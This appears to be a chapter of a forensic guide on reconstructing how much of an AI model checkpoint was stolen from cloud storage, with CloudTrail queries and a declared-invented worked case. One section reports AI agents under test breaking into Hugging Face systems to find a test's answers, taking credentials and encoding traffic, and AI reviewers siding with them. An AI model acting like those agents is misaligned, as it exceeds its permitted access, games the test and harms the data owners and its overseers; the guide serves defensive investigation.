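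Azure's metrics break down a storage account's traffic by operation and credential type. Suppose they show that `GetBlob` sent 2 TB between 02:00 and 03:00 under shared access signatures. If the company's servers normally sign in through Entra ID, somebody probably used a signed link to download as much data as the checkpoint contains. The metrics don't show which link was used or, if the account holds five 2 TB checkpoints, which model was downloaded. Azure keeps these metrics for about three months.

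### GuardDuty findings

GuardDuty is AWS's threat detection service. Its S3 Protection feature analyses data events even if the customer hasn't set up a trail to keep them. According to tecRacer, the company must be using GuardDuty, and the feature is on by default only for accounts created since July 31, 2020.

A finding usually gives the role or access key, the network address and the bucket. An investigator can learn from it that an identity read from a bucket in an unusual way, but it doesn't list everything that identity downloaded. The underlying events don't become available to the customer afterwards.

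GuardDuty identifies unusual activity partly by comparing it with past behaviour, so a theft under an inference role may stand out less than the same download by an accountant. A lack of findings is therefore poor evidence that nothing happened. According to the practitioner's blog post, GuardDuty is probably the only common source of help in detecting thefts from S3, which may be true of alerts.

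### Hugging Face and the intruder's own records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Investigators recovered much of the agents' own logs, so they could start with the agents' actions instead of searching storage records for suspicious reads.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customer or partner data. To analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, it first tried commercial models, but their safety systems blocked requests containing real attack commands. It then used AI agents running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials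 involved and separated real effects from decoy activity. Hugging Face said this took hours instead of days.

A fuller timeline followed on July 27. According to the summary reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face had recovered about 17,600 actions, dated July 9 to July 13, from logs on an outside server that the agents had used as a base. Hugging Face compared them with its own records from its API and the machines that process datasets. Capital One had done something similar with the commands in the thief's posted file, but it had only three commands.

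An intruder's log is good evidence of what the intruder tried to do, but weaker evidence of what succeeded. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed. The log may also need decoding. The agents had encoded much of their traffic, and a simple search found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators found after decoding it, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). A recovered log may be incomplete, so a file's absence from it doesn't prove that nobody read the file.

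Hugging Face concluded that the agents accessed five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to the test. It found no effect on other customer-facing models or datasets. The only customer records the agents read were operational data about search queries. Noze also reports that Hugging Face used network flow logs, which record traffic between addresses, to rule out bulk extraction from one internal database. Copying a whole database produces a lot of traffic, so flow logs can support that conclusion, but they can't show that nobody took a few rows.

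The disclosure doesn't show which storage logs existed. Hugging Face may have confirmed the five datasets from records of individual reads, or identified them from the agents' logs and its general platform records. An outsider therefore can't judge how reliably Hugging Face ruled out a sixth dataset.

Hugging Face corrected its account several times, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. It clarified that the recovered activity lasted four and a half days, about two and a half of them inside its own systems. This affects an investigation because the dates determine which logs to search. It also withdrew its claim that the five datasets contained answers to the test, saying only that they appeared to be connected. Hugging Face further clarified that the outside server belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and that Modal's own platform had not been compromised.

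OpenAI's technical report of August 26 lists specific downloads, including a private 16 MB archive, a private 731 MB file from a user's account and four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. The agents downloaded the 731 MB file twice, by different routes. In another case, an agent read ten protected rows from a dataset used to evaluate models. Some of these items may belong to the five datasets. Few victims can expect this kind of information, because it depended on the organization responsible for the intrusion examining its own systems and publishing the results.

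AI analysis of such logs needs checking. The research groups METR and Redwood Research separately reviewed the agents' behaviour and used other AI agents for much of the reading, at a cost of roughly $400,000 over six days. According to breached.company (2026), the groups found the reviewing agents "often unreliable", and some adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. An investigator who uses AI to list the shards an intruder read should ask it for the original log entry behind each one, then count the shards and bytes with an ordinary program.

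## A worked reconstruction of the reads on one checkpoint

The company, times, addresses and request counts in this investigation are invented. The log fields and the behaviour of the download programs come from published documentation and source code. The company keeps the trillion-parameter example checkpoint in an S3 bucket as 400 shards of 5 GB each, and CloudTrail logs data events for the bucket.

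At 05:12 UTC on November 14, 2026, an alarm reports that somebody is using an inference server's credentials from an address outside AWS. At 05:20 the company revokes the `inference` role's current sessions. Its investigators then have to find out how much of the model has been taken.

AWS's *Accelerate incident response with Amazon Security Lake* works through a similar case, in which a user called `Service_Backup` downloads and deletes files of credit card data. The security team starts from the time of the alert, lists the user's actions, and then searches S3 data events for the files involved. The same order works here. AWS's example treats a `GetObject` event as a downloaded file, which is reasonable for a small CSV file, but downloading a 5 GB shard can produce 597 such events. These investigators therefore also have to measure how much of each file S3 sent.

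### Listing every key and version

The investigators first list everything under `prod/`, including old and deleted versions, with each object's size, creation time and ETag (an identifier that changes with the contents). AWS's *get object attributes* describes a command that takes a key and version ID and lists the parts in which the object was uploaded. Some programs download an object in those same parts, so the parts affect what the log should contain.

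Each of the 400 shards has only one version, saved on November 2, so a read record that doesn't list a version can refer to only one set of weights.

The investigators search for copy events and find that a backup job copied all 400 shards to a bucket called `example-backup` on November 3. The trail doesn't cover that bucket, and they note this gap at the start because it limits what they can conclude.

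### Collecting and grouping the reads

CloudTrail's management events show that nobody has changed the trail since November 2, so it should have recorded reads of the main copy throughout. This query covers the days around the alarm:

```sql
WITH reads AS (
  SELECT useridentity.principalid AS role_session,
         useridentity.accesskeyid AS access_key,
         sourceipaddress AS address,
         useragent AS program,
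         json_extract_scalar(requestparameters, '$.key') AS object_key,
         try_cast(json_extract_scalar(additionaleventdata,
             '$.bytesTransferredOut') AS bigint) AS sent
  FROM cloudtrail_s3_events
  WHERE account = '111122223333'
    AND region = 'us-east-1'
    AND timestamp BETWEEN '2026/11/13' AND '2026/11/15'
    AND eventname = 'GetObject'
    AND errorcode IS NULL
    AND json_extract_scalar(requestparameters, '$.bucketName')
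        = 'example-weights'
    AND json_extract_scalar(requestparameters, '$.key')
        LIKE 'prod/model-%-of-00400.safetensors'
)
SELECT role_session, access_key, address, program, object_key,
       count(*) AS responses,
       count_if(sent IS NULL) AS unknown_size,
       max(sent) AS lower_bound,
       least(5000000000, sum(sent)) AS upper_bound,
       count_if(sent = 8388608) AS full_pieces,
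       count_if(sent = 389632) AS end_pieces
FROM reads
GROUP BY 1, 2, 3, 4, 5;
```

The result has one row for each combination of session, key, address, program and shard. If `unknown_size` isn't zero, some events had no byte count and the upper bound is too low.

The query identifies sessions by `principalId`, which contains the role's unique ID as well as the session name, because names alone can mislead. AWS's incident responders have seen intruders create roles whose names differ from a real role's name by one similar-looking letter.

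AWS publishes a query that totals downloads by user and bucket. Here it would combine the intruder's reads with the server's, because both used the same role session. The query also divides the byte count by 1,073,741,824 and labels the result GB, so a complete 2,000 GB download appears as 1,863 GB. An investigator who compared that figure with the checkpoint's size would wrongly think 7 percent was missing.

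AWS's companion query for network addresses leaves out those ending in `.amazonaws.com`, which belong to AWS services. A theft investigation should include them, since an intruder can use an AWS service to move data. The `invokedBy` field identifies the service that made such a request.

### Removing the reads that jobs explain

After adding up the rows for each reader, the investigators compare them with the deployment schedule and the job scheduler's records:

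| Reader | Requests for shards | Data sent | Matching job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 inference servers, from the company's address | 9,552,000 | 80 TB | Planned restart at midnight |
| Evaluation role | 238,800 | 2 TB | One evaluation run |
| Research role, from a shared notebook | 400 | 40 MB | None |
| Inference role, from 198.51.100.23 | 183,146 | 1,534 GB | None |

The outside reader accounts for less than 2 percent of the requests. Its role, session name and access key all belong to one of the 40 servers, so an investigator who filtered out every read under a known server's identity would also have filtered out the thief's reads. A job explains a read only if the address, time and amount also match that job.

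The amount of data read matters most if an intruder works from the server itself, because the intruder's reads then come from the same address as the legitimate ones. Each of the 40 servers should have received about 2 TB from the company's address, and each did. If one had received 3.5 TB, the investigators would have had to explain the extra 1.5 TB.

They repeat the search back to November 2 and find no other unexplained reads. The research role made 400 reads, one per shard, and each returned about 100 KB, which fits a program reading only the headers. They still have to account for the outside reader.

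### Bounds on coverage without byte ranges

The outside reader received data from 310 shards between 02:31 and 05:20. In round numbers, S3 sent 5 GB from each of 290 shards, 2 GB from each of 12 and 7.5 GB from each of 8. S3's logs don't record byte ranges, so these totals could include the same bytes more than once.

The totals still limit how much the reader can have. Call the shard's size S and the sizes of the responses b1, b2 and so on up to bn. A single response covers one unbroken span of the file and contains no byte twice, so the reader received at least as many distinct bytes as the largest response. It can't have received more than S3 sent, or more than the file contains:

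```text
largest of b1 ... bn  <=  distinct bytes  <=  smaller of S and (b1 + ... + bn)
```

The lower bound is the true figure if every other response fell inside the span of the largest one. The upper bound is the true figure if no responses overlapped, or if they overlapped but still covered the whole file. Different shards share no bytes for this purpose, so the investigators can calculate the bounds for each shard and add them up. The largest response here was 8 MiB for every shard:

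| Shards | Sent from each | Lower bound for each | Upper bound for each | Upper bound for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 290 | 5 GB | 8.4 MB | 5 GB | 1,450 GB |
| 12 | 2 GB | 8.4 MB | 2 GB | 24 GB |
| 8 | 7.5 GB | 8.4 MB | 5 GB | 40 GB |

The upper bound for the session is 1,514 GB, or 75.7 percent of the checkpoint. The lower bound is 310 times 8 MiB, or about 2.6 GB, which is 0.13 percent.

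The upper bound is enough to show that this session didn't receive the whole checkpoint, since at least 486 GB is missing. The index file lists which parameters were in the 90 shards that the reader never received.

This conclusion depends on the log being complete, which AWS doesn't guarantee. The company's usage report is a check on the log. AWS's *The anatomy of ransomware event targeting data residing in Amazon S3* recommends a default measure called `DataTransfer-Out-Bytes`, which gives the amount of data S3 sent to the internet. For November 14, the report shows 1,540 GB, 6 GB more than the log. Even if all the extra data came from unlogged reads of the checkpoint, the upper bound would rise only to 1,520 GB, or 76 percent.

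On each of the other days since November 2, the usage report shows less than 10 GB of internet traffic. The total for those days is too small to include the missing 486 GB, even if somebody had taken it from the unlogged backup. The report can't rule out reads of the backup by a machine in the same AWS Region, because those don't count as internet traffic.

### What the response sizes add

The lower bound is so far below the upper one because the reader fetched the shards in small pieces. If S3 had sent each shard in a single 5 GB response, the two bounds would be equal. The sizes of the responses narrow the gap:

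| Shards | Responses of 8,388,608 bytes | Responses of 389,632 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 290 | 596 | 1 |
| 12 | 238 | 0 |
| 8 | 894 | 1 |

(The counts are identical within each group to keep the arithmetic simple. Real ones would vary.)

The first pattern matches a complete download by AWS's standard Python client at the default settings in *Source code for boto3.s3.transfer* (AWS, 2015). *download.py*, a copy of the client's code published by the Linux distribution Debian, shows the procedure. The client gets the file's size, divides the file into pieces and requests them in order from the start. The last request gives a starting position but no end, so S3 returns the rest of the file.

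The 389,632-byte response therefore probably contains the end of the file, and the other 596 responses are the right number to cover the rest.

Few, if any, of the 290 shards are probably incomplete. If a connection breaks, the client requests the whole piece again, which normally leaves a short response and an extra request in the log. None of the 290 shards has either. For one of them to be incomplete, the client would have to receive at least one piece twice in full, fail to fetch the same number of other pieces, and still reach the end of the file. That could perhaps happen to one shard, but it is hard to believe that it happened to many without producing an unexpected request count for any of the 290.

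The 8 shards with 7.5 GB fit an interrupted download. Their records show 298 pieces, a break at 03:40, and then a full run of 597 responses. The reader probably has all of these shards, and the first 298 pieces were downloaded twice.

Reads of the 12 shards with 2 GB read from each stop at 05:20, when the company revoked the sessions, and the log shows no end piece for any of them. Because the client works forward through a file, the reader probably has roughly the first 2 GB of each. After 05:20 the log shows denied requests for the other 90 shards, which suggests the reader wanted the whole checkpoint.

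On this reading the reader has 298 complete shards and part of 12 more, a total of 1,514 GB. How firm that figure is depends on what the investigators assume:

| Assumptions | Least received | Most received |
|---|---|---|
| The log is complete and its byte counts are right | 2.6 GB (0.13%) | 1,514 GB (75.7%) |
| Also, the reader used the standard client, and S3 sent every full-sized piece five times in each run | 303 GB (15.1%) | 1,514 GB (75.7%) |
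| Also, no full-sized piece repeated except where a download restarted | 1,514 GB (75.7%) | 1,514 GB (75.7%) |

The middle row assumes an extreme case in which every piece needed five attempts, the client's default maximum. With that limit, 596 full-sized responses must include at least 120 different pieces. The calculation allows one run for most shards and two for the 8 that restarted. Even in this case, the reader would have received over 300 GB.

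The byte counts also measure what S3 sent. If the reader's machine crashed or its disk filled up, the reader might have kept less.

### Other download programs

The last two rows of the table depend on the reader having used the standard client. Other programs divide a shard differently:

| Program, at its default settings | Responses for one complete 5 GB shard |
|---|---|
| AWS's standard Python client | 596 of 8,388,608 bytes and one of 389,632 |
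| AWS's older Go download client | 953 of 5,242,880 bytes and one of 3,535,360 |
| AWS's tools for PowerShell | One for each part in which somebody uploaded the shard |
| AWS's faster client, called CRT | Sizes that depend on the machine and the upload |

The Go client's piece size comes from Debian's *download.go*, and dividing the shard size by it gives the number of responses. AWS describes the PowerShell behaviour. If the company had uploaded its shards in 8 MiB parts, the PowerShell tools would leave the same response sizes as the Python client, and the investigators would need the part numbers in the server access log to tell the two apart.

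CRT is the most likely to confuse an investigation at an AI company. AWS's command-line tool switches to it automatically on certain Linux machines with GPUs or AWS's own AI chips, so the same command can leave different patterns in the logs when run on a laptop and on a training server.

CRT used to fetch objects in fixed 8 MiB pieces. In October 2025, TingDaoK (2025), a contributor to the client, proposed calculating the piece size from the machine's memory, the target speed and the parts in which the object was stored, while keeping 8 MiB as the fallback for the first request. AWS's code now describes a default size that varies with the target speed and memory limit. Larger responses would help the investigators because the lower bound rises with the size of the largest response.

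To see what log entries the program leaves, the investigators use the version named in the user agent to download one shard to a test machine, then compare the new entries with the original ones. A match supports their interpretation but doesn't prove it, because someone could have written a custom client that uses the same sizes. If the pattern matched no known program, only the first row of the assumptions table would apply.

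The standard client also attaches the file's ETag to each ranged request, and S3 rejects the request if the object has changed, so all the pieces of a completed download come from the same contents. This makes no difference for shards that have only ever had one version, but it would for a key that gets overwritten, such as `latest`.

### From the shared role to one machine

The outside reader used the `inference` role, which 40 servers share. The session name, `i-0a1b2c3d4e5f67890`, is the ID of one of those servers. In their guide, AWS's incident responders use the session name to trace stolen credentials to a compromised machine, but they point out that it doesn't identify a human user.

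A second field, `credentialsIssuedTo`, can confirm the machine. AWS describes it as the resource connected with where AWS issued the credentials. In a July 2026 record in Classmethod's *Trying Out the New "UserIdentity Filtering" Feature in CloudTrail Network Activity Events*, the field contains an EC2 instance ID. Neither this field nor the session name shows where someone later used the credentials.

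The server and the outside address, 198.51.100.23, used the same access key. The server used it to load the model just after midnight, and the outside address used it from 02:31. Somebody had obtained the server's credentials in between.

The record's `ec2RoleDelivery` value is 2.0, which means the credentials came from the newer version of EC2's metadata service. In the case in AWS's guide, the value was 1.0, indicating the older version, and an intruder had tricked a flawed web application into requesting the credentials. The newer version requires a token first, and AWS says the basic form of this attack can't obtain one. The investigators therefore start by looking for someone who ran programs on the server.

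AWS advises matching CloudTrail timestamps with network flow logs and application logs for the suspicious address. The flow logs record a connection from 198.51.100.23 to the server at 02:09. The server's records show a login to the `deploy` account at the same time, using a key shared by six engineers and the deployment system.

The evidence doesn't show who logged in. It could have been one of the six, or a thief who copied the key from any machine that held it. The outside address belongs to a hosting company, and the investigators would need help from that company or the police to learn who rented it. The other 39 servers accept the same login key, so the investigators have to examine those too.

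### When people share a role

The small reads by the research role came from SageMaker Studio Classic, an AWS service for writing and running code in notebooks. All the company's researchers use one role there, and AWS's *Monitoring user resource access from SageMaker AI Studio Classic with sourceIdentity* confirms that CloudTrail can't show which user acted when users share a role.

AWS addresses this by recording a source identity, in this case the user's profile name. The name also appears on requests from training jobs the user starts. But this doesn't work in shared spaces, where several people use the same workspace. The 400 reads came from a shared space with five members. The investigators can ask all five, but they can't use CloudTrail to rule any of them out.

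Source identity works better when people assume roles directly. According to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*, nobody can change the source identity during a session. But AWS doesn't control what value the user or login system supplies, so if engineers can enter any name, a source identity of `alice` is no better evidence than a session name.

It wouldn't have identified the outside reader, because the inference role's credentials go to a server and no person takes on the role.

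### Grading the findings

In AWS's Security Lake example, the team stops after the log analysis to review what it knows and what it still has to do. AWS's guide also tells responders to note any content they can't recover because a log was off. The investigators do both by giving each finding one of three grades. A finding is "established" if it follows from the records, assuming they are accurate. It is "consistent with the records" if it is the best explanation but others remain possible. It is "undetermined" if there isn't enough in the records to decide.

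| Finding | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| S3 sent 1,534 GB from 310 shards to 198.51.100.23 | Established | CloudTrail events, with a similar total in the usage report |
| The reader used credentials issued to server `i-0a1b2c3d4e5f67890` | Established | Session name and access key |
| This session received no more than about 76% of the checkpoint | Established | Upper bound, plus the unexplained 6 GB |
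| The reader has 298 complete shards and about 2 GB of each of 12 others | Consistent with the records | Response sizes, if the reader used AWS's standard client |
| The reader meant to take the whole checkpoint | Consistent with the records | Denied requests for the other 90 shards |
| The research role read only shard headers | Consistent with the records | One response of about 100 KB per shard |
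| Who logged in to the server | Undetermined | Shared login key and rented outside address |
| Who in the research team read the headers | Undetermined | No source identity in shared spaces |
| Whether a machine inside AWS read the backup copy | Undetermined | No read log for `example-backup` |

New evidence can change a grade. If the police found all 400 shards on the rented server, the third finding would still be true of this session. But the company would know the thief had the whole model and would have to look for another source, starting with the backup.
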